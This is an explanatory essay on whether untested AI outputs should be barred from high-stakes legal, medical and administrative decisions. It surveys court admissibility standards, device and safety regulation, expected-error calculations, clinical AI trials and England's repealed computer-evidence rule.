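# When unverifiable AI outputs should be barred from high-stakes decisions by default

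## What default exclusion means and where it is already practised

Decisions about people's liberty, health, benefits and safety are increasingly made with AI outputs, such as a risk score, a reading of a scan, a draft police report or a calculation in an expert's file. Often nobody has tested the system for that job or checked its answer. Courts, medical-device regulators and safety engineers faced the same problem long before AI, and they refused to rely on certain kinds of evidence or equipment until someone showed that they worked. It is still unsettled whether the same approach suits AI outputs, and a trust dispute in upstate New York shows how the question comes up.

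In *In re Weber* (2024), a case before the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, a nephew complained that his aunt, the trustee of money his father had left him, had kept a property in the Bahamas too long. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have gained if $250,000 from a sale in 2004 had gone into an index fund. Ranson testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. He could not recall what he had typed, what sources Copilot had drawn on or how it had reached an answer. The court then typed a similar question into Copilot on one of its own computers and got $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. Two more court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

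The judge, Jonathan Schopf, had already rejected Ranson's damages figures on other grounds, including a starting date more than three years too early, so Ranson's use of Copilot did not determine the outcome. Schopf conceded that the three answers were close (they differ by about 0.3 per cent) but held that any variation called the tool's reliability into question. This argument is weaker than his observation that the record held no evidence of Copilot's reliability, either in general or as Ranson had used it. Three identical answers could share one mistake, such as leaving out the fund's fees, and three slightly different ones might be accurate enough for the purpose. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

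Default exclusion extends this courtroom rule to a general policy. Nobody may use an output in a decision until its proponent, the party that wants it used, shows that it is reliable enough. The gatekeeper is the judge, regulator or official who decides whether the proponent has shown this. Admitting an output means allowing its use, in a trial or anywhere else. The policy is meant for high-stakes decisions, those with serious effects on a person's liberty, health, safety, rights or livelihood, and doesn't cover uses such as film recommendations.

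Whether such a rule helps depends on the baseline, which is how well people make the decision without the AI output. Suppose officers at a benefits agency decide 90 claims in 100 correctly on their own. If a system's advice would raise that to 94, keeping it out is a false exclusion, and four more claims in every hundred are decided wrongly. If the advice would lower it to 85, letting it in is a false admission. The system's own accuracy is not enough to tell these cases apart. A system that errs more often than the officers can still help them if its mistakes fall on different claims and they know when to overrule it, while a more accurate one can hurt if they follow it at the wrong moments.

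Real cases are harder to classify. *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (ABC News, 2026) describes a hearing in Maricopa County, Arizona, after a 29 October arrest for drunk driving. The trooper reported a speed of 100 miles an hour, a smell of alcohol, open containers and every sign of intoxication in the roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that an AI tool, Truleo, had helped write it. Daniel Fenzel, who presided, said he could not tell whether the AI had written the factual allegations. He therefore could not find probable cause and released the man. The police department's representative replied that troopers must check every draft against body-camera footage and are responsible for its accuracy. If this trooper did so, the report was probably sound and the release looks like a false exclusion. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police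 report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) adds that the man then missed his court date on 12 November.

A few weeks earlier, the Arizona Court of Appeals had dealt with the opposite complaint, a possible case of false admission. Before sentencing a killer, a trial judge had watched an AI-generated video of the dead victim speaking. ABC News reported that the appeal court found the procedure fundamentally unfair and ordered a new sentencing.

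### What "unverifiable" can mean

An output is unverifiable if nobody has established its reliability, either by testing the system or by checking the output itself. Sometimes a test is possible but nobody has run it. Anyone could give Copilot ten thousand investment calculations with known answers and count the errors, but Ranson presented no such study. In other cases, present methods offer no adequate test. For example, a score may predict whether a defendant would commit a crime if released. Researchers can compare the score with events only for defendants whom judges release, because nobody can observe what those kept in jail would have done. Default exclusion requires the proponent to run an adequate test if one exists; otherwise, it bans the output until methods improve, unless the gatekeeper accepts some weaker kind of evidence.

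An unexplained output is also different from an untested or untestable one. Engineers may be able to measure how often a neural network is wrong even if they don't know why it gives a particular answer. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to US federal evidence rules, accepts in its draft Rule 707 on AI evidence that studies showing a low error rate can make up for a missing explanation.

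A proponent can establish reliability through validation or an output check. Validation means showing by test that a system is accurate enough for a stated use, in conditions like those of that use. It depends on a description of the intended use, meaning the task, users, population and setting for which the system is offered and tested. An output check establishes that a particular output is right, regardless of what is known about the system that produced it. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert in August 2026 because the expert's report cited academic articles that an AI had invented. The invented citations could be found by looking for the articles, without knowing the chatbot's error rate.

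In *Weber*, Ranson could have produced a study of Copilot's arithmetic, or redone the calculation from the fund's past returns and shown his working. The second option would have taken much less work, but it would also have made Copilot's output unnecessary as evidence.

### Expert evidence in US courts

Most evidence in an American trial has to meet only a low standard to be admitted. To show a jury a photograph or a letter, for instance, a party only needs to offer enough evidence for the jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Expert opinion must meet a higher standard because jurors have little means of judging an unfamiliar technique.

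The oldest version comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered a precursor of the lie detector. Frye, on trial for murder, wanted a scientist to testify about his blood pressure under questioning. The theory was that lying takes effort and telling the truth does not, so a liar's blood pressure should rise as the questions approach what he is hiding, while a truthful but frightened person's should start high and fall. The trial judge refused the testimony, and refused again when the defence offered to have the test done in front of the jury. The appeal court upheld the conviction. It wrote that a technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet generally accepted this one.

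The opinion is very short, and it neither gives an error rate nor asks for one. Under *Frye* the gatekeeper finds out what specialists think, which spares judges from doing science. The price is that an accurate new method has to wait for its field to come round, while a familiar bad one gets in. (Here it was the accused who lost his evidence, so exclusion does not always protect the weaker party.)

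New York still follows *Frye*, and *Weber* shows where AI evidence has difficulty meeting the test. Ranson insisted that people in fiduciary services generally accept the use of such tools for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication to support this. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, a 2022 decision in which New York's highest court allowed software analysis of DNA after experts had explained the mathematics at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles. Wide use of a tool in a profession is poor evidence that the profession has found it accurate.

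In 1993, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* replaced *Frye* in the federal courts. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced general acceptance as the sole test, and that trial judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's method is sound. It offered five factors, none of them strictly required, which can be applied to Ranson's use of Copilot in *Weber*. The first is whether the method can be tested and has been. Copilot's calculations could be tested but, on the evidence in *Weber*, had not been. The second is peer review and publication, which give other specialists a chance to find flaws. The third is the known or potential error rate, which Ranson did not supply. The fourth is whether there are standards for carrying out the technique. Ranson could not recall his prompt, so he could hardly show that he had followed any. The fifth is general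 acceptance, which can still count for or against a method but no longer decides the matter alone.

*Daubert* concerned scientists and left some doubt about whether it applied to experts whose knowledge comes from practice. *Kumho Tire v Carmichael* (1999) settled the question. According to the official summary of *Kumho Tire*, a federal appeals court had held that the opinion of Carlson, a tyre analyst, rested on skill and experience and so fell outside *Daubert*. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the judge's duty as gatekeeper covers technical and other specialised knowledge as well as science, though the judge may choose which of the *Daubert* factors fit. The ruling matters for machine learning because its outputs resemble a craftsman's judgement in that both draw on many past examples and neither need rest on a theory that anyone can write down. After *Kumho Tire*, the lack of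 such a theory does not exempt expert evidence from the judge's scrutiny.

The test is now in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and DiCello Levitt's *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* gives the current text. The party offering the testimony must show that the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, that the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. The third requirement resembles validation, while the fourth is closer to an output check because it concerns how the expert applied the methods in this case.

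The proponent must show that these requirements are "more likely than not" met, a standard that the *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) wrote into the rule. The change took effect on 1 December 2023 after more than 500 comments, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. The Supreme Court had already set this standard in 1987 for all preliminary questions of this kind. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that many courts and litigants had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, leaving the jury to hear the expert and decide how much to believe. On that reading, a judge admits doubtful methods and trusts the other side to expose them. In some courtrooms, a rule of default exclusion was therefore becoming something close to default admission, and it took the rule-makers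 thirty years from *Daubert* to write the standard into the text. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI outputs would do well to state the burden and standard of proof in its first sentence.

State courts follow their own rules and remain split between *Daubert* and *Frye*. Maryland adopted *Daubert* only in 2020, by a vote of four to three. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland Joins "Supermajority" of States Adopting Daubert Standard* (2020) describes the decision as the end of a long drift. California and Illinois keep *Frye*, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Admissibility of Expert Testimony Chart* (2018), last updated in March 2026. Alabama uses both. NCJI's *Evidence Standards by State* (2023) notes that *Frye* most likely still governs scientific testimony there in family, juvenile and probate cases and in non-felony trials of adults. One court could therefore ask about professional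 opinion of an AI output while another asks about its error rates.

### Medical devices and hazardous plant

Under American law, the manufacturer of a medical device must declare its intended use before selling it. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer must also give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that offers reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for that use. The agency weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk. Testing software that spots strokes on adults' brain scans shows very little about how it performs on children's scans, so permission to sell it for use on adults does not extend to children.

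In practice, the FDA's control is looser than this suggests. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and most AI devices have taken that route. Many low-risk devices need no review. Doctors may use a device for something other than its intended purpose, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Congress has also narrowed the definition of a device to exclude some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which functions are excluded.

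In safety engineering, operators may have to show that a system is safe before they use it. Britain adopted this rule for offshore installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988. The operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The argument must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which means that the operator keeps adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

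An operator cannot test a platform by destroying hundreds of copies, so it has to base its safety argument on the design, the failure records of components and experience elsewhere. When an error rate cannot be measured, safety engineers still apply default exclusion, but they accept a reasoned case instead. This makes their practice the most suggestive of the three for AI outputs that cannot be tested directly.

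### Standards of proof

In each of these fields, a method, product or operation is excluded by default if its proponent offers no evidence for it. A judge who hears nothing about a method's reliability should exclude it, a company that owes the FDA evidence and submits none may not sell its product, and an operator without an accepted safety case may not start. The fields differ considerably in what the proponent must prove and how strong the proof must be.

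Part of the difficulty is that "reliable enough" runs two quantities together: how often a method may err, and how sure the gatekeeper must be that it errs no more often than that. Let *e* be the method's true error rate, *t* the highest rate the decision can tolerate, and *p* the degree of confidence the gatekeeper needs. The proponent then has to show that

P(*e* ≤ *t*) > *p*.

Rule 702 in effect sets *p*, the required confidence, at one half and leaves *t*, the tolerable error rate, to the judge. Two judges can therefore apply it faithfully to a method that is wrong one time in ten and reach opposite decisions. Aviation regulators expect the designers of large airliners to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This sets a very strict *t* and leaves more of *p* to engineering judgement. The FDA's "reasonable assurance"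 standard sets no number for either, and the risk it tolerates rises with the expected benefit. On an oil platform, the tolerable risk depends partly on the cost of adding another safeguard.

The consequences of refusal also differ. An oil platform that is refused permission to start up earns nothing, but it cannot explode. A patient whose doctor cannot buy a new device gets the older treatment. A judge, benefits officer or parole board that excludes an AI output still has to decide the case. If AI is excluded, most of the decisions in which people now want to use it will therefore be made as they would be without it, which may be good or very bad.

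## Deciding whether exclusion should be the default

A gatekeeper usually has to set the default before anyone knows whether a system helps. Suppose officials who decide without AI get 10 per cent of cases wrong. If a new system is good, officials using it will get 4 per cent wrong. If it is bad they will get 25 per cent wrong, because they will follow it into mistakes they would not have made alone. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Let *q* be the probability that the system is good. The error rate to expect from admitting it untested is then

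4*q* + 25(1 − *q*) = 25 − 21*q* per cent.

The expected error with the system in use is below 10 only if *q*, the probability that the system is good, is more than 15/21, or about 0.71. The threshold is this high because a bad system adds 15 points of error, while a good one removes only 6. A gatekeeper who thinks the system has a 60 per cent chance of being good should therefore still keep it out.

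Excluding the system until it has been tested can produce fewer errors than either admitting it untested or excluding it forever. At *q* = 0.8, the expected error rate is 8.2 per cent if the system is admitted untested and 10 per cent if officials continue without it. Suppose a perfect test exists. Four times in five the system passes and errors fall to 4 per cent, and otherwise officials carry on at 10 per cent, so the average after the test is 5.2 per cent. Compared with admitting the system untested, testing first raises the expected error rate by 1.8 points during the test and lowers it by 3 points afterwards. It therefore reduces total expected errors if the number of decisions made after the test is more than 0.6 times the number made during it. If officials make 10,000 decisions during the test, for example, more than 6,000 must follow it. If *q* is below 0.71, waiting for the test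 adds no expected errors, because the gatekeeper would not have used the untested system anyway.

Real tests are less helpful than this. If the test wrongly passes one bad system in four, the average error rate afterwards is 5.95 per cent and the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The later decisions also count only until the developer changes the system so much that the test result no longer applies, which can happen quickly with AI. But officials can keep using the system while they test it. If they use it in a random half of cases, errors during the test average 9.1 per cent, and with a perfect test the ratio falls to 0.3.

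### Changing the assumptions

The calculation so far counts all errors equally, but a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more of the worse kind. If the average mistake with the system does twice as much harm as the average mistake without it, *q* has to exceed 0.95. If it does two and a half times as much, even the good system is no improvement. If it does half as much, a *q* of 0.24 is enough.

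Irreversibility favours exclusion when the harm from using a bad output is permanent and the harm from waiting can be put right. An agency that pays a benefit late can pay the arrears, but a court cannot give back the years someone spent in jail because of faulty software, as England's Horizon convictions showed. Irreversibility alone does not favour exclusion when relying on human judgment also risks permanent harm, as when a patient could die because a doctor misses an infection.

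It also matters whether the gatekeeper can undo the admission. If ordinary use reveals as much about the system as a test would, and just as quickly, then admitting it at *q* = 0.8 gives 8.2 per cent errors at first and 5.2 per cent later, which is better than testing first. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest where errors stay hidden, as they do with bail scores and with benefit refusals, where someone wrongly refused may never appeal. A system also becomes harder to withdraw once an agency has let its experienced staff go.

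The answer depends most on the baseline, which is how often unaided officials are wrong. If they are wrong 20 per cent of the time, a *q* of 0.24 is enough to justify admitting the system untested, but a *q* of 0.95 is needed if they are wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Two agencies with different baselines could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same software from the same evidence.

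Delay does more harm when decisions are urgent. In an epidemic, most cases may arrive while the test is still running. If 10,000 patients need a decision during the test and only 5,000 afterwards, the ratio is 0.5 and the gatekeeper at *q* = 0.8 should admit the system at once. Urgency doesn't justify admitting a system with a *q* of 0.5, though, because using it would probably make the emergency worse. People who cite urgency often also have a better argument, which is that the unaided decisions are very bad.

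The last assumption concerns scale. Suppose a thousand offices make a thousand decisions each. Without AI they make about 100,000 errors. If each office picks its own system and each system independently has an 80 per cent chance of being good, the total will almost certainly be within several thousand of 82,000. If they all use the same system, the expected total is still 82,000, but there is a one-in-five chance of 250,000 errors. A second opinion from another office would not help much, because it would come from the same model. A government that especially wants to avoid the very bad outcome therefore has a reason to exclude the shared system at a *q* where it would admit many separate ones. Scale also makes testing more worthwhile, because one test informs a million decisions, and a gatekeeper can begin with ten offices instead of a thousand.

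### Evidence from medicine on what exclusion costs

Medicine offers the best evidence on how much accuracy a gatekeeper might give up by excluding AI. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses in steps, deciding what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revising its hypotheses as results come in. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this with most medical AI, which receives all the findings at once. MAI-DxO has a large language model play a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes five roles. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and the other two watch costs and check for consistency.

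The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with the full case file answers only what they ask. If they order a test that the original doctors never ran, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was off track. Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one, using a scale that doctors wrote. In the earlier version, doctors reviewed 508 of the simulated answers and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, none of which gave the diagnosis away.

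Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of complex benchmark cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent. If that gap held in real emergency departments, excluding the system would leave 33 more patients in every hundred with a wrong diagnosis.

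There are good reasons to doubt that it would remain nearly that large. The journal chooses its cases because they are hard and instructive, and the physicians worked alone, whereas a generalist would send many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues note that none of the journal cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease that is not there. A tool that readily diagnoses rare illness would do well on such cases but could do a lot of damage in an ordinary clinic. Everyone worked by text, so nobody examined a patient, and nobody received treatment. The study also compared the system with physicians, while a hospital deciding whether to allow its use would want to know how physicians do with its help. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given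 a start date.

Researchers have begun to include real cases in these studies. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency cases. The summary still recommends using such models only as an adjunct until prospective studies, which follow patients from the time of the decision, have validated them.

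Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built a language model into its electronic records to read clinicians' notes and comment on the diagnosis and treatment. A team that included Penda staff studied the tool in live care and reported the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The study detected no significant difference in the outcomes that patients reported, but doctors who reviewed the notes found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

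Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed with a randomised trial. They assigned 103 clinical officers, health workers with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the aided group and 2.0 per cent in the unaided group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics (one clinic supplied 1,088 aided patients and 401 unaided), so the comparison adjusted for clinic and clinician is the better guide. In that comparison, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not show that the model helped patients.

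The trial also did not show that the model was useless. The central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per thousand patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The same 16 clinics had handled 78,366 consultations in three months of 2024. At that volume, the model would prevent about 390 treatment failures each quarter, at four US cents a patient. Wrongly excluding a model could therefore do substantial harm that is still too small for a trial of nearly ten thousand people to detect. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and the researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

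Aided officers did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that changes in notes are easier to attribute to the model than changes in deaths, which matter more but have many other causes. A gatekeeper who accepts better notes as proof will sometimes admit tools that don't help patients, but waiting for evidence of fewer deaths will take a very long time.

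The effect may have been small partly because the clinicians often didn't fully follow the model's advice. Reviewers looked at 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert, and rated its output safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the reviewers thought their decision to follow or ignore it was unjustified in 716. An accurate system gives little benefit if people ignore it, so its score on simulated cases is a poor estimate of the improvement a gatekeeper can expect.

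These studies make it quite likely that keeping language models out of clinics reduces accuracy in some settings, but they do not show that it has caused deaths. The gap in accuracy looks far smaller in live care than in the simulations. The studies also suggest a third possibility, which the 4-or-25 example leaves out, that the system makes very little difference either way. The more likely this is, the less the choice of default affects errors, and the more that choice depends on the cost of testing.

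### Untested human judgement

Default exclusion requires evidence that an AI system is reliable without requiring the same of the people who decide without it. Few agencies know how often their officers are wrong, and courts do not publish error rates for judges, so many human decisions are unverifiable too. Default exclusion therefore favours untested human judgment, which may be worse than the AI system's output.

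Penda's records give this objection some force. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had doctors review 1,469 consultations from mid-2024, when the tool ran on GPT-4o. The doctors found a safety concern in 547 (37 per cent) of the clinicians' first notes, and rated the potential harm as severe or life-threatening in 137 of these. They found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8 per cent) of the model's responses. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the model worked from the clinician's notes and the clinician had a patient to examine. Still, anyone who wanted to keep the tool out because of its harmful advice would have to explain why the safety concerns in the clinicians' notes were acceptable.

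The same review shows why the model's lower rate is not enough to decide the default. Clinicians carried 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations into their final notes, fully or in part, which may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The reviewers judged that the tool reduced a risk in 118 consultations and failed to do so in 548. They found no patient harmed by the bad advice, but the review had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off overall.

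Defenders of exclusion reply that people can be questioned and held responsible. A lawyer can ask a doctor why she ruled out a stroke, and her answer may expose a fact she overlooked. In *Weber*, the New York trust case, the expert could not give such an explanation for Copilot's output. If the doctor was careless, she can lose her licence or have to pay damages, which gives her a reason to take care and the patient some redress.

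Both points are sound, but they support a weaker conclusion than their defenders want. People often make up their reasons after deciding, and a confident witness can be wrong. Responsibility improves decisions only when somebody discovers the mistakes. Professionals can also remain responsible when they use AI, since a doctor who signs a diagnosis is still answerable for it. The reply is strongest where the output effectively determines the decision and nobody who understands the output will answer for it.

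Another reply is that human judgement has been tested indirectly to some extent, since doctors pass exams and then spend years under supervision. Language models pass the exams too, but passing is weaker evidence of good judgement in a model. This is because a person who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can almost always notice when a patient is confused or two records have been swapped, and nobody can assume this of a model.

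The comparison with human judgement does not justify admitting AI outputs untested. Somebody has to decide the case, so a gatekeeper cannot exclude human judgement until someone has validated it. The comparison does support measuring human error rates along with the system's. An agency that demands an error rate from a software company should find out its own, for example by having a second officer decide a sample of old cases without seeing the first decision. Otherwise it cannot tell whether an 8 per cent error rate is good.

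### The precautionary argument

Some defenders of exclusion object to weighing expected errors because nobody knows *q*. They appeal instead to the precautionary principle from environmental policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that, where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, went further and placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, as default exclusion does with anyone who wants to use an unverifiable output.

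One exact version of the principle is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the error rate is at worst 10 per cent under exclusion and 25 per cent under admission, so the gatekeeper excludes the system. The rule does not depend on the probability, so the gatekeeper would exclude the system even at *q* = 0.99, when the expected error rate under admission is 4.2 per cent.

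The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, because inaction also carries risks. Excluding a diagnostic system, for example, risks missed diagnoses, and the principle seems workable only if people overlook that risk. They often do, because the victims of a bad system can be identified and can sue, while patients whom an excluded system would have saved usually never find out. Officials who fear blame will therefore exclude too much even without a precautionary principle.

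The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in 2006. It applies only when there are no reliable probabilities, when the risky option could turn out unacceptably badly, and when people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. This answers much of Sunstein's objection, but it also means the principle no longer covers many medical uses. Patients at a clinic with poor care have a great deal to gain, and exclusion guarantees them only the poor care they already get. The narrow version fits better where the existing process is tolerable and a mistake would be serious, such as when an untested score could be used to lengthen prison sentences.

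The gatekeeper does not know *q*, and the developer usually knows more about the system. If untested systems are admitted by default, a developer with a bad system has every reason to avoid a test. Excluding them gives a developer who believes in the product a reason to pay for one. The default can therefore change which systems are submitted and how much anyone learns about them. The simple calculation does not include this advantage of exclusion, which depends on the test being affordable. Otherwise, exclusion also keeps out good systems whose developers cannot afford the test.

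### When each default wins

Exclusion is the better default when people already make the decision fairly well and there is little independent reason to expect the system to do better. The case is stronger if the system's errors would stay hidden or do permanent harm, and if someone can test it well soon enough to benefit many later decisions. Sentencing and bail scores often meet the first conditions, but the hidden errors that strengthen the case for exclusion also make the scores hard to test.

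Admission before testing is better when the baseline is poor, earlier evidence from similar uses puts *q* well above the threshold, and mistakes show up quickly enough for the gatekeeper to withdraw the system. Penda's clinics came close to meeting these conditions. The clinicians' notes often raised safety concerns, the tool was cheap, officers could overrule it, and staff could telephone patients within two weeks. Even there, Penda learned far more by giving the tool to half of the officers than it would have by giving it to all of them.

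If no adequate test is possible, the gatekeeper cannot achieve the 5.2 per cent outcome and must choose between 8.2 and 10 per cent. On these numbers, admission is better whenever *q* is above 0.71, but it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence without a test. A gatekeeper who has only the developer's word should exclude the system, unless the decisions made without it are so bad that even a doubtful system would probably improve them.

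## England's rule on computer evidence and the burden of proof

From the mid-1980s until 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales excluded statements produced by computers by default. Parliament then repealed the rule, and the courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless someone gives them reason to doubt it. Between 1999 and 2015, hundreds of people who ran post offices were wrongly convicted on evidence from faulty accounting software. One legal system has therefore tried both defaults on the same kind of evidence, which makes it the closest historical test of "inadmissible unless validated".

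Under section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, a party could use a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only by showing that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate, and that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times. If the computer had been faulty, the party could instead show that the fault had not affected the document or its accuracy. The rule applied to both the prosecution and the defence.

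The Act also made it easy for parties to comply. Someone in a responsible position in relation to the computer's operation could sign a certificate, vouching for its contents only to the best of their knowledge and belief. The certificate did not need to include test results, a list of known faults or an error rate. It neither validated the system nor checked its output, and could mean little more than that a member of staff had noticed nothing wrong.

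### What the courts accepted as proof

In *R v Shephard* (1992) the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided how much a witness had to know about a computer to testify that it was reliable. The evidence included till rolls from a Marks & Spencer shop, and a store detective had testified that the till was reliable. Lord Griffiths held that parties would very rarely need an expert and could usually call someone who knew what the computer was supposed to do and could say that it was doing it. Michael Turner, a forensic computer examiner, objected in Computer Weekly (1993) that the detective, who was also the main prosecution witness, did not pretend to understand the machine. Lord Griffiths' view is reasonable for a till, because staff and customers soon notice wrong prices, but much less reasonable for a system whose users cannot see its mistakes.

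*DPP v McKeown* (1997) concerned a breath-testing machine with an inaccurate clock. A lower court had taken section 69 to exclude evidence from a computer that was not working properly. The House of Lords sensibly disagreed, since the clock had no effect on how the machine processed the breath reading. Lord Hoffmann also called the purpose of section 69 "relatively modest". The prosecution had to show that the computer had handled its data properly, and the magistrates or jury then decided whether the resulting statement was likely to be true. Elkington (2024) points out in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* that a computer can operate properly on bad data and produce wildly inaccurate evidence.

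The rule could still help a defendant who had no access to the computer system when the organisation behind the records would not cooperate. In 1994 magistrates convicted a police officer named Munden of trying to obtain money from his bank by deception, after he told the bank that money had gone from his account. On appeal his lawyers questioned the reliability of the bank's computer records. The bank refused to supply evidence to back up its statements, and the prosecution had to drop the charge. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, later said that many if not most of the victories in computer cases had depended on section 69, though this was a campaigner's impression and not a count.

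### The case for repeal

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to English law, proposed repealing section 69 in 1995 and confirmed the proposal in 1997. Some of its complaints were practical. At one trial in Isleworth, the court spent 15 to 20 hours of a five-week hearing on whether the evidence satisfied the section. Computers were becoming too complicated for anyone to examine and certify in full, and a party who had received a printout from another organisation often could not say how that organisation's computer worked. The Commission also thought that the main cause of error was people entering wrong data, which the section did not address.

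Five bodies told the Commission that section 69 had caused them trouble: the Inland Revenue, the Crown Prosecution Service, the Department of Trade and Industry, BT and the Post Office. At the time, the Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own sub-postmasters, who run its branches under contract. In July 1995 the Post Office (1995) wrote that the section was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asked for a presumption that the machine was in working order. In October it added that the sub-postmaster was often the only person who used the computer in a branch. A sub-postmaster accused of theft might therefore be the only person able to give the evidence that section 69 required.

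This was a real difficulty, because a guilty sub-postmaster could have defeated a case by declining to confirm that the computer was working properly. But the argument depends on users of an accounting program being able to tell whether it adds up correctly. With a large networked system, often only the people who maintain it can tell.

In *The Law Commission and section 69*, James Christie (2023), a software-testing consultant, checked the experts the Commission had cited and found that it had misread them. The Commission took its point about data entry from Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, who had made it while complaining that the equivalent rule for civil cases was too lax. Stephen Castell, a computer consultant, had recommended repealing section 69, but only alongside new standards for how organisations design and manage their systems. The consultation paper offered readers a choice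 between keeping the section and repealing it, but not the option of writing a better test.

The Commission foresaw the main danger. It wrote that the courts would apply the new presumption so that nobody was convicted merely for failing to produce evidence of a malfunction when they were in no position to do so. Parliament did not put this assurance into law. The House of Lords agreed to the repeal after one short speech, in which the government cited the cost to businesses of signing certificates and sending staff to court (Hansard, 1999).

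### How the presumption works

The official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, which repealed section 69, set out what each side must show. A prosecutor who relies on a printout does not at first have to prove anything about the computer, because the court presumes that it was working properly. If the defendant brings evidence that it might not have been, the prosecutor must prove that it was.

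The defendant has to raise a doubt, not prove a fault, but even that can be hard when the computer system is large. *Presumption that computers are reliable*, a briefing on the rule, explains that such presumptions exist to save the time and expense of proving the obvious. That is fair for a wristwatch or a set of traffic lights. With a large accounting system, though, the evidence that might raise a doubt is in error logs, change records and support calls, which belong to the other side or its supplier. A defendant who doesn't know that a log exists can hardly ask for it by name, and courts refuse broad requests as "fishing expeditions". Even if he had the log, he would need to pay an expert to read it, and legal aid rarely covered the fee.

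Under the presumption, a court in effect treats a defendant's failure to show a fault as evidence that the computer worked. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the defendant was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose that one disputed shortfall in ten comes from a software fault, and that a defendant would find evidence of a real fault 80 per cent of the time with full access to the logs but only 2 per cent of the time without it. These figures are invented, and they assume that nobody finds a fault where there is none. If a defendant with access finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If a defendant without access finds nothing, it falls only to 9.8 per cent. The court draws the same conclusion in both cases, even though finding nothing without access is almost no evidence that the software worked.

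### The Horizon prosecutions

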